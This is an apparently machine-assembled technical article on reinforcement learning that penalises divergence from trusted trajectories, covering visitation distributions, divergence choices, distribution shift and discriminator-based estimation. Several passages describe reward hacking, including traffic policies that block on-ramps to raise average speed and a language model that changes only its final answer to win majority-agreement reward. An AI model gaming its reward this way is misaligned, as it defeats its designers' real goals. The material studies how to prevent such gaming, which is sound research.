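# Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving trusted trajectories, and how it behaves under distribution shift

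## What does the penalty measure, and what makes a distribution trusted?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The program often trains in one environment and works in another. For example, roboticists commonly train a controller in simulation and then install it on physical hardware, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that they often need further techniques to bridge the gap between the two. Problems arise when training leads the controller into situations that the simulator models incorrectly, or where the reward no longer tracks what its designers wanted. In one family of methods, the designer guards against this by choosing trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) that there is some reason to trust, and subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the controller's own trajectories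 depart from them.

### A robot and its simulator

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state distribution, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

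J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

*An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a foot placement that works in one environment but slips in another because the friction differs. The running example here is a toy version with invented numbers. A legged robot is upright, slipping or fallen. While upright, it can take long strides, which earn a reward of 1 per time step, or short steps, which earn 0.7. It earns nothing while slipping or fallen. A slipping robot recovers with probability 5/8 and falls with probability 3/8, and a fallen robot stays down. Every run starts with the robot upright, and γ is 0.8. The simulator (the source environment) and the real robot (the target environment) differ only in how often an upright robot slips.

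| Gait | Environment | Chance of slipping | Time upright / slipping / fallen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long strides | Simulator | 1/8 | 0.80 / 0.08 / 0.12 | 4.0 |
| Short steps | Simulator | 0 | 1.00 / 0 / 0 | 3.5 |
| Long strides | Robot | 1/2 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Short steps | Robot | 1/8 | 0.80 / 0.08 / 0.12 | 2.8 |

Training in the simulator therefore produces long strides, and on the robot long strides are the worse choice.

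### Visitation distributions

The shares of time in the table are discounted, so that early moments weigh more than late ones. They form the state visitation distribution d, which has two extensions, μ for state-action pairs and ν for whole transitions:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

μ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s)

ν(s, a, s′) = μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the shares sum to one. Many papers call these distributions occupancy measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also gives a recursive form that is useful for calculation, in which a state's share is (1 − γ) times its starting probability plus γ times the probability that flows into it from all states. For long strides in the simulator, the upright share is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.80 × 7/8 + 0.08 × 5/8) = 0.80.

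Summing ν over the next state gives μ, and summing μ over actions gives d, so ν carries the most information. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) also defines the state version as a marginal of the transition version, though it uses the letters μ and ν differently. The environment's dynamics directly affect ν. For example, going from upright to slipping on a long stride accounts for 0.80 × 1/8 = 0.10 of the discounted time in the simulator and 0.50 × 1/2 = 0.25 on the robot.

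These distributions matter because they determine the return. Write the return as a sum over time steps, and at each step sum the reward over all possible transitions, weighted by their probabilities. Exchanging the order of the two sums collects, for each transition, the quantity Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′), which is ν(s, a, s′)/(1 − γ). Hence

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ν(s, a, s′) r(s, a, s′)

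For long strides in the simulator this is 0.80 × 1/0.2 = 4.0, as in the table. A policy that produces the same ν in the simulator and on the robot therefore earns the same return in both, for any reward function.

### The penalised objective

The methods in this family have a common form:

maximise J(π) − α D(ν of the policy ‖ ν of the trusted trajectories)

Here D is a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and α is the penalty weight. Either d or μ can take the place of ν. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues, 2023) compares the transitions a policy makes in the source environment with transitions recorded in the target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares state-action distributions and writes the weight as λ. It also multiplies the return by 1 − γ, which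 removes the division from the formula above. When γ is 0.99, a weight of 1 in this convention corresponds to a weight of 100 in the formula above, so a weight taken from one paper may need converting before it is used in another.

What the weight does is easiest to see in a single decision, where the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (defined below) from a reference policy π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum, with β as the weight:

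π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β)

Suppose the reference policy takes long strides 10% of the time, and long strides earn 1 more unit of reward than short steps. With a penalty weight of β = 10, the optimal policy takes long strides 10.9% of the time. With β = 1 the share is 23%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.96%. For any positive β, the optimal policy gives zero probability to actions that the reference policy never takes.

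A penalty on visitation distributions behaves similarly at the extremes, although the dynamics limit which distributions a policy can reach. With a weight near zero, training produces the ordinary policy that maximises reward in the source environment. With a very large weight, the policy imitates the trusted trajectories as closely as the dynamics allow and mostly ignores the reward. Daoudi and colleagues point out that both extremes can produce similar policies in their set-up. This makes sense because the policy trained in the source environment also produced the target recordings. On a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur, a weight of 5 did worse than no penalty, and they suspect that oversized gradient updates corrupted the learning. Their best results came when the penalty and the reward term had about the same scale.

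### Five divergences

Here, p is the policy's distribution and q is the trusted one. *VERaiPHY*, a statistical reference for physicists (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), defines four of the divergences used in this literature. The chi-squared formula comes from Laidlaw and colleagues.

- Total variation, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event.
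- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from p.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m) with m = ½(p + q), is a symmetric relative of KL that always stays finite.
- Chi-squared divergence, Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1, is the average of the ratio p/q over samples from p, minus one, and it grows very fast where q is small.
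- Wasserstein-1 distance, the minimum of Σ c(x, y) |x − y| over all plans c for moving probability from x to y so as to turn p into q, is the least cost of that move.

Take long strides in the simulator as p = (0.80, 0.08, 0.12) and long strides on the robot as q = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). The total variation is ½ (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18) = 0.30, which is simply the gap in time spent upright. On transitions instead of states it rises to 0.45, because ν also registers the changed chance of slipping. The KL divergence on states, with natural logarithms, is

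0.80 ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.20) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.30) ≈ 0.193

With p and q exchanged it is 0.223, so the order matters. The difference is much larger for short steps in the simulator, where p = (1, 0, 0). KL(p ‖ q) is ln 2, or about 0.69, while KL(q ‖ p) is infinite because q gives probability to states outside the support of p (the set of states with non-zero probability). Wasserstein distance remains informative even when two distributions share no states, but it needs a notion of distance between states, and the labels "upright" and "fallen" do not define one.

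In a real problem nobody can write these distributions down, and the algorithm has to estimate the divergence from samples, usually with a classifier.

### What the trajectories are trusted for

Nothing in the formulas says where q comes from. There are three common sources, and the grounds for trusting them are quite different.

Expert demonstrations are evidence about what is worth doing. *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* (Kang, Jie and Feng, 2018) uses them in tasks with sparse rewards, where an untrained policy may explore for a long time without receiving any reward. Its penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the state-action distributions of the policy and the demonstrator. Kang and colleagues assume that the expert's actions beat the current policy's by some margin early in training, but the expert need not be optimal, and they expect that the policy may overtake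 it later. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes a stronger expert, whose return is within a small amount of the best possible. Its method first fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, then penalises KL divergence from that fitted policy, summed along the trajectory. This action-level penalty compares action probabilities in the states the new policy visits.

Recordings from the target environment are evidence of what is physically possible there, but the recorded behaviour may still be poor. Daoudi and colleagues use only five such trajectories, which their source-trained policy generates in the target environment. The toy robot shows why feasibility is not enough. Suppose the recordings contain only long strides. The total variation distance between states in the simulator and in the recordings is then 0.30 for long strides and 0.50 for short steps. Long strides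 already do better in the simulator, and the penalty favours them further, so no penalty weight will produce the short steps that work better on the robot. Daoudi and colleagues discard target trajectories that perform poorly, to avoid misguiding the penalty, so in practice their method also relies on some judgement of quality.

Laidlaw and colleagues treat an accepted policy, which they call the base policy, as evidence of where a reward can be trusted. They study proxy rewards, which only approximate the true objective, and assume that the proxy and true rewards correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. In their traffic simulation the base policy imitates human driving, and for chatbots it is the language model before reinforcement learning. The base policy need not be especially good, but they define reward hacking relative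 to it, as when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

### Three kinds of shift

*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) describes the standard setting for a shift in dynamics, known as off-dynamics reinforcement learning. The source and target MDPs differ only in their transition probabilities, and the source is easy to query while access to the target is limited. Small errors in the transitions can accumulate along a trajectory. Optimisation makes this worse, because it may favour behaviours that do well because of the simulator's mistakes. In separate tests, Daoudi and colleagues raise gravity from 10 to 14 for a pendulum, the mass of a running robot from 14 to 20, and the friction of its feet from 0.4 to 1. In other tests they disable joints or replace a linear motor model with a non-linear one. All of these targets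 are simulations, and each changes a single property. A physical robot would probably differ from its simulator in several ways at once.

A reward can also stop being valid while the dynamics stay the same. In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, and the proxy reward is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy that maximises average speed has the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Traffic follows the same rules as before, but the policy has moved into states where higher speed no longer goes with shorter commutes.

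Then there are states and actions that the trusted data never covered. Research on learning from fixed datasets has a number for this, the single-policy concentrability coefficient, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as

C* = max over (s, a) of μ*(s, a) / μ_data(s, a)

where μ* belongs to the optimal policy. A value near 1 means that the data look like an expert's. Suppose the recorded robot chooses between long strides and short steps by coin toss. It then spends about 0.31 of its discounted time upright and taking short steps, against 0.80 for a robot that always takes short steps, and C* is 2.6. If the recordings contain only long strides, C* is infinite. In that case, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), consistent improvement from the data alone is impossible. Nor can anyone compute C* exactly from the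 data, since it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists limited coverage separately from the mismatch between the data and the optimal policy's visits, and the toy robot shows the difference. The coin-toss recordings have the wrong proportions but omit nothing important, whereas the long-stride recordings omit the action that matters. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which adapts a real legged robot's policy inside a learned model of its dynamics, warns that a model trained on data from a single policy makes plausible but wrong predictions outside a narrow region. Its remedy is to record behaviours varied enough to cover the policies that fine-tuning is likely to reach. A visitation penalty alone cannot supply the missing information, so it treats a safe short step that nobody recorded the same way as a dangerous one.

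## Why compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it picks?

It is much cheaper to keep a policy's action probabilities near those of a reference policy than to keep its visits near the reference policy's visits. A program that holds both policies can read off their action probabilities in any state and compute the divergence directly. Visits also depend on the environment, so the program has to estimate them from trajectories. For KL divergence, the difference between the two penalties has an exact form. Since μ(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s), the log-ratio of two state-action distributions is a sum, and the divergence splits accordingly:

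KL(μ ‖ μ₀) = KL(d ‖ d₀) + E[KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))]

The subscript 0 marks the reference policy, and the average is over the states the learned policy visits. The last term is the action-level penalty. It leaves out KL(d ‖ d₀), the divergence between the two policies' state visits, which can be by far the larger term in long tasks.

Take a robot that patrols a corridor with a one-way exit. At every step it either stays or leaves for good. The reference policy leaves with probability 0.1% per step and the learned policy with probability 1%, and γ is 0.99. At each step in the corridor, the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference is

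0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0230 − 0.0090 ≈ 0.014 nats

(a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). A policy that leaves with probability p is still in the corridor after t steps with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so its discounted share of time off the corridor is

γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This gives 0.00099/0.01099, or 9.0%, for the reference policy and 0.0099/0.0199, or 49.7%, for the learned one. The KL divergence between the state distributions is 0.55 nats. The action-level penalty averages only 0.007 nats, because the learned policy spends half its discounted time in the corridor and the policies agree everywhere else.

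Multiplying the action-level penalty by a hundred could make up for this, but it would also raise the penalty on changes that do not matter. Suppose the robot also chooses at each step which of two lights to flash, with no effect on where it goes. Raising the probability of one light from 50% to 58.4% is penalized by about 0.014 nats, as much as the tenfold rise in the exit rate.

Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Their proxy reward counts the cost of insulin, and the policy trained on it tends to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy, yet the patients' typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

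### From conservative updates to visitation penalties

Researchers first met this problem when they asked how far a single training update should change a policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy π, compared with following π from the start. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built on this quantity. The return of any new policy π′ satisfies

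J(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s, a)]

where the average runs over the new policy's states and actions. Nobody knows which states the new policy will visit before running it. Algorithms therefore maximise a surrogate, L(π′), which averages over the old policy's states instead.

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step once it is outside the corridor and nothing inside it. After multiplying returns by 1 − γ, so that the highest possible value is 1, the reference policy earns 0.09. The surrogate predicts 0.83 for the learned policy, but that policy actually earns 0.50. The prediction is too high because it weights the advantage of leaving as though the robot were still in the corridor 91% of the time.

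Kakade and Langford responded with conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share α of an approximately greedy policy into the old one. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the greedy policy has an average advantage of 𝔸 across the states the old policy visits, then α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4R guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8R. (Values and advantages are both scaled by 1 − γ here.) With R = 1, 𝔸 = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. They also showed that learning can stall when the policy changes how often it visits each state. In a two-state example, ordinary gradient learning improved behaviour in one state, which cut the share of time spent in the other from 20% to about one in ten million, so the policy hardly learned there. Their algorithm avoids this by restarting from a broad distribution of states.

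Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any stochastic policy:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × max over s of KL(π(· | s) ‖ π′(· | s)), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest absolute advantage. For the corridor the penalty comes to about 24,000, although no return can exceed 100. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical coefficient would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, sets a limit δ on the KL divergence instead, and averages it over the old policy's states because a separate limit for every state would be unmanageable. This gives up the strict guarantee of improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later bounded how much return such a step can lose, as a function of δ. The older method has a similar gap between theory and practice. According to *Monotone and Conservative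 Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacked a version with function approximation, such as a neural network, that kept its guarantee at every step.

All these methods limit changes in action probabilities in order to limit changes in visits. Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, proposed to penalise the change in visits directly. They start from a bound in which the visits appear explicitly. In terms of total variation (TV), it reads

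J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 2ε/(1 − γ) × TV(d′, d)

where d′ and d are the new and old state distributions and ε is now the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, in absolute value. Replacing visits with action probabilities takes a further inequality, which they credit to *Constrained Policy Optimization*:

TV(d′, d) ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × E[TV(π′(· | s), π(· | s))]

The average is over the old policy's states. Touati and colleagues omit the factor ½ in total variation, so their constants look different. The extra factor is 99 when γ is 0.99. In the corridor, the inequality bounds the gap between the state distributions at 0.81, and the true gap is 0.41.

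PPO-DICE adds a visitation penalty to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a successor of TRPO that clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The penalty is the KL divergence between the state-action distributions of successive policies, which a discriminator estimates using only the old policy's samples. PPO-DICE sets the penalty weight to the 90th percentile of the advantages in each batch, since fixed weights worked well only in a fairly narrow range on one test task. Clipping was still necessary, because without it the policy learned faster at first and then collapsed.

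On 19 randomly selected Atari games, with ten runs each, PPO-DICE had the higher mean score on 13 and PPO on 6. PPO-DICE averaged 6,650 to PPO's 4,060 on Kangaroo but 19,000 to PPO's 29,000 on BattleZone, and several of the other differences were well within the noise. PPO-DICE also improved on PPO and TRPO in most of the simulated physics tasks. The policies trained and performed in the same environment, so these experiments are evidence about stable training. The penalty used the previous policy as its reference, which moves at every update, so it slowed the drift without limiting its total size, which would require a fixed reference.

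### A limit on what action-level penalties can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no action-level penalty for departing from a fixed base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their theorem covers every penalty of the form g(average f-divergence between action distributions), where g is strictly increasing and g(0) = 0. An f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, averages a convex function f of the probability ratio. For any such f and g, and any correlation r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment where the proxy and true rewards have correlation r under the base policy. There, some policy improves the penalised proxy objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

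The construction has four states. In two of them the agent stays forever, and the proxy and true rewards are equal, at +1 in one state and −1 in the other. In the third state the true reward is +1 and the proxy reward is −1, and in the fourth these are reversed. The agent can move from the third state to the fourth but never back. The base policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and the learned policy with probability 2(1 − γ). The remaining states offer no meaningful choice, so every gain in proxy reward is an equal loss in true reward.

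With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the exit probability rises from 1% to 2%. When returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, the proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by 0.083. The average KL divergence between action distributions is only 0.00033, so a linear KL penalty would need a weight of about 254 to cancel the proxy gain. With γ = 0.999, the gain is almost the same, but the weight would have to be about 2,580. As γ approaches 1, the action-level divergence approaches zero while the harm stays roughly constant, so for any fixed f and g there is some γ at which the penalty fails. By contrast, the chi-squared penalty on state visits, at the weight that follows from the paper's main theorem, is 0.144 for both values of γ, which is more than the proxy gain.

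The proof picks the discount factor after f and g, so it does not exclude a penalty whose weight grows with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). For bounded rewards, the earlier inequality between visits and action probabilities shows that such a penalty can in principle give a guarantee. But its weight also suppresses harmless changes, like the choice of light in the corridor. The theorem does not imply that an action-level penalty fails in every environment.

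A visitation penalty can fail too. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in four small gridworlds. It compares a safe policy that serves as the reference, a policy that exploits the flawed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. For the true-reward policy to beat both others, the penalty's weight must be low enough for it to beat the safe policy and high enough for it to beat the exploiting one. With a KL penalty on visits, no weight met both conditions in two of the gridworlds, in any of ten runs, under either way of choosing actions. In those two gridworlds, the exploit earned too much reward, or stayed too close to the safe policy's visits, for distance alone to rule it out.

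### Single responses, long conversations and tools

The two penalties are equal for a chatbot that gives a single response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes a response, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the usual objective as this score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If the whole response counts as one action, this is a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per episode in which the policy does not influence the situations it faces. The state distributions d and d₀ are then identical, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that the action-level and visitation penalties are equal for every f-divergence.

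The action-level and visit-level penalties also agree when each token (a word or word fragment) is a separate action and the state is the text so far, but only for KL divergence, and only if the action-level penalty is a discounted sum over steps instead of an average. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the log-ratio of visits is the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens. Chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens. If 100 independent tokens each have a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the sum is 5, but the divergence between the distributions of whole responses is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130.

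A KL penalty on actions and one on visits can be equal and still both be too weak. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training in which a model earns reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own sampled answers. Changing the whole line of reasoning adds to the KL penalty at many tokens, whereas settling on one final answer adds to it at only a few. The model can therefore earn reward with the smallest penalty by changing its answer and leaving its reasoning mostly alone. A KL penalty on visits would have the same value, so switching to it would not help.

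The single-response argument no longer holds when a model has a conversation or uses tools, because what it writes early on affects what it reads later. A slightly different search query can return different pages, and an edit to a file can change the results of later tests. A penalty averaged over a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure these changes in what the model reads. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for such agents.

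How far the two comparisons diverge depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, each state still has only one history. The probabilities of the tools' replies cancel from the ratio, and the summed KL penalty still equals the KL divergence between visits. If the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a folder, many transcripts can lead to it. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a text-based household task that kept issuing a command to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps brought the reply "Nothing happens." An observation like that can follow many different histories. Merging histories cannot increase KL divergence, so the summed action-level penalty becomes an upper bound on the visitation penalty. In the corridor, the summed action-level penalty is 0.71 nats and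 the penalty on state-action visits is 0.56 nats.

A small KL limit per token can still permit large changes over a long task. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the history before each turn separately from the text within the turn. It proves that a limit of δ per token permits a divergence of up to Lδ per turn, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With a limit of 0.001 nats and turns of 1,000 tokens, the model's behaviour may shift by up to 1 nat per turn. *TeamTR* (2026) applies similar reasoning to several language-model agents that work together, and uses the KL divergence per token to bound the shift in the situations they reach.

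### Rare states and missing states

When a penalty compares visits, the choice of divergence determines how heavily it penalises rare states. Let ℓ be the log-ratio of the policy's visitation probability to the trusted one. KL(policy ‖ trusted) is the average of ℓ over the policy's visits, and chi-squared is the average of e^ℓ, minus 1. Each visit's contribution therefore grows linearly in ℓ under KL and exponentially under chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues write the two as averages of ℓ + e^(−ℓ) and e^ℓ + e^(−ℓ). When both distributions have the same support, these expressions exceed the true divergences by 1 and 2 respectively, and these constants don't affect the optimisation.

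Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in some region of the state space. The table shows how each divergence changes as the trusted distribution's share of time in that region falls. It treats the rest of the state space as one region.

| Divergence | Trusted share 0.1% | Trusted share 0.0001% | Trusted share 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
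| KL(policy ‖ trusted) | 0.014 | 0.082 | infinite |
| KL(trusted ‖ policy) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chi-squared | 0.081 | 100 | infinite |

Between the first two columns, KL(policy ‖ trusted) rises about sixfold and chi-squared more than a thousandfold. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the square root of chi-squared, which grows more slowly but still reaches 10 in the middle column. In *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, Trivedi, Bhandari and Narang (2026) raise the related objection that a KL limit on policy updates controls an average, so KL can stay small while a few probability ratios become very large.

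Chi-squared is stricter than KL because it gives more weight to regions that trusted trajectories rarely reach, which also makes it harder to estimate. In the middle column, almost its entire value comes from a region that supplies one trusted sample in a million, and most datasets would contain no samples from there. Experiments have not settled which divergence works better. Touati and colleagues found that KL beat chi-squared in every environment where they compared them, but chi-squared usually matched or beat KL in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues. Touati's group wanted stable updates, while Laidlaw's wanted protection against a flawed reward. Touati and colleagues also used a more numerically stable formula for KL than for chi-squared, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence.

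In theory, the infinite values in the last column bar the policy from every state outside the trusted support. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence do not, and they stay at their maximum values of 1 and ln 2 whenever the two distributions share no states. A policy that moves closer to the trusted states without reaching them therefore gets the same penalty as before. Wasserstein distance does shrink as the policy gets closer. Moving 1% of the policy's time to a state 30 units away adds 0.3 to the distance, while moving it to a state 3 units away adds only 0.03.

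### The direction of KL divergence

KL(policy ‖ trusted), which many papers call reverse KL, penalises a policy for visiting states where the trusted distribution has little probability, but allows it to stop visiting most of the trusted states. KL(trusted ‖ policy), or forward KL, penalises a policy when it stops visiting trusted states, and penalises it only slightly for visiting new ones. In the table, forward KL barely changes when the trusted share falls to zero.

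*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) illustrates the danger of forward KL using data with two separate clusters of actions. A policy with a single peak that covers both clusters is centred between them, on actions that nobody recorded. Under reverse KL, the policy fits one cluster instead. For example, if the trusted trajectories show a robot passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, forward KL may favour driving into the obstacle.

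The direction of the KL divergence matters less for small updates. Schulman and colleagues measure it from the old policy to the new one, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that their guarantee also holds with the direction reversed. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most √(KL/2), and because total variation is symmetric, KL in either direction bounds it.

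With a fixed or imperfect reference, forward and reverse KL can lead to different results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematical reasoning and got better results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked clearly better. Its reference was a rough modification of the current policy, meant to keep plausible but unlikely tokens available, and reverse KL made the model imitate that reference too closely. Reverse KL suits a designer who worries about unfamiliar states, as long as the trusted distribution shows where the policy can safely go. If the reference only lists options worth keeping, forward KL preserves them and leaves the policy free to explore others.

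## How is the divergence estimated from a few trajectories?

The toy robot has three states and known slipping probabilities, so a few lines of arithmetic give its visitation distributions. A real robot's state is a list of joint angles and velocities, which hardly ever repeats exactly. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that in such environments neither the policy's distribution nor the recorded data's distribution has a closed form. Only samples of the data are available.

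Counting visits does not solve the problem because, as Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a finite set of demonstrations in a large environment contains no visits to most state-action pairs. A policy that matched those counts exactly would have to avoid every pair missing from the demonstrations.

Comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories is also impractical. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of its ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps, just as chi-squared divergence compounds across tokens. A few trajectories would then dominate any estimate. The main methods therefore compare visits, using a classifier, an equation for the flow of visits, or distances between samples.

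### Training a classifier

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a discriminator on samples from the policy and from a demonstrator. Let h(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that sample x came from the policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the original GAIL paper gives high values to the learner, but many other papers reverse the labels. Training maximises

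E_p[ln h(x)] + E_q[ln(1 − h(x))]

where p is the policy's distribution and q the trusted one. A single point x contributes p(x) ln h + q(x) ln(1 − h). Setting the derivative p/h − q/(1 − h) to zero gives

h*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and therefore p(x)/q(x) = h*(x) / (1 − h*(x))

The classifier yields the density ratio without a formula for either density. Substituting h* into the training objective gives 2 JS(p ‖ q) − 2 ln 2, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that this holds exactly only if the classifier has infinite capacity. Ho and Ermon leave out the factor ½ in JS, so their version has no 2 in front of it.

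The policy receives −ln h(x) as a reward at each step, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that GAIL passes only the reward to the policy, whereas an image generator trained against a discriminator receives the discriminator's gradients directly. At the optimum h*, a small change in h has no first-order effect on the training objective, so a small policy update that raises the average of −ln h also lowers the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A larger update leaves the discriminator out of date.

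With a task reward added, the procedure is:

```
Input: trusted samples Q, policy π, discriminator h, weight α
repeat
    run π in the source environment and collect samples S
    update h to increase  mean_S[ln h(x)] + mean_Q[ln(1 − h(x))]
    for each x in S, set  r_imit(x) = −ln h(x)
    update π with a small step that increases the return of r + α r_imit
```

When the discriminator is close to optimal, this α corresponds to weighting the Jensen-Shannon divergence by 2α/(1 − γ) in the penalised objective. Daoudi and colleagues learn separate value functions for the task reward and the imitation reward, then combine the two advantages.

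Suppose the recordings show the real robot taking long strides, with q = (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) for upright, slipping and fallen. The current policy chooses long strides or short steps with equal probability, which gives p = (0.889, 0.044, 0.067) in the simulator. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.889/1.389 = 0.64 for upright and 0.18 for the other two states, so the imitation rewards are 0.45 and 1.70. Long strides would give an average imitation reward of 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 1.70 = 0.70 per step and short steps 0.45, so the imitation reward moves the policy towards long strides. Once the policy always takes long strides, a retrained discriminator outputs 0.62 and 0.29, and the rewards become 0.49 and 1.25. The divergence has then fallen from 0.095 to 0.051, and it cannot fall further because the simulated robot slips less often than the real one.

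The imitation reward is higher for falling than for standing because the recordings contain more falls than the simulator produces. The divergence estimate is correct, but the penalty pushes the policy to copy those falls.

The estimate also depends on the discriminator's inputs. Short steps on the real robot and long strides in the simulator happen to give the same share of time in each state. If the recordings contained short steps and the policy took long strides, a discriminator that received only states would output ½ everywhere, and the penalty would have no effect. Adding the action to the input would let the discriminator tell the two apart.

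### Turning the output into a reward

Several functions of h are larger where the trusted trajectories go more often, but they penalise departures very differently. The table gives three of them for an optimal discriminator.

| Reward per step | Equal shares | Policy's share 100 times larger | Trusted share 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln h | 0.69 | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| ln(1 − h) | −0.69 | −4.62 | −0.01 |
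| ln((1 − h)/h) | 0 | −4.61 | 4.61 |

GAIL's reward, in the first row, never falls more than 0.69 below its value at a perfect match, however far the policy strays. It mainly encourages visits to trusted states that the policy neglects. The second form mainly discourages visits to unfamiliar states. The third form, averaged over the policy's visits, equals minus KL(policy ‖ trusted), which Daoudi and colleagues list as the objective of a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A designer who is mainly worried about unfamiliar states has reason to prefer the second or third form.

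The sign of the reward also matters when an episode can end early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how an agent with an always-positive reward can follow the expert until just before the goal, then alternate between expert and non-expert actions to keep collecting reward. An always-negative reward instead favors ending the episode early. For example, a robot stops accumulating penalties if it falls and the fall ends the episode.

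### Estimating ratios without running the new policy

GAIL needs new samples after every policy update. When running the policy is expensive or risky, it would be better to use existing recordings to estimate how often the policy visits each state-action pair. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) does this by estimating the ratio w = μ_π/μ_data, where μ_π is the policy's state-action distribution and μ_data is that of the recordings. The recorded transitions may come from several unknown policies.

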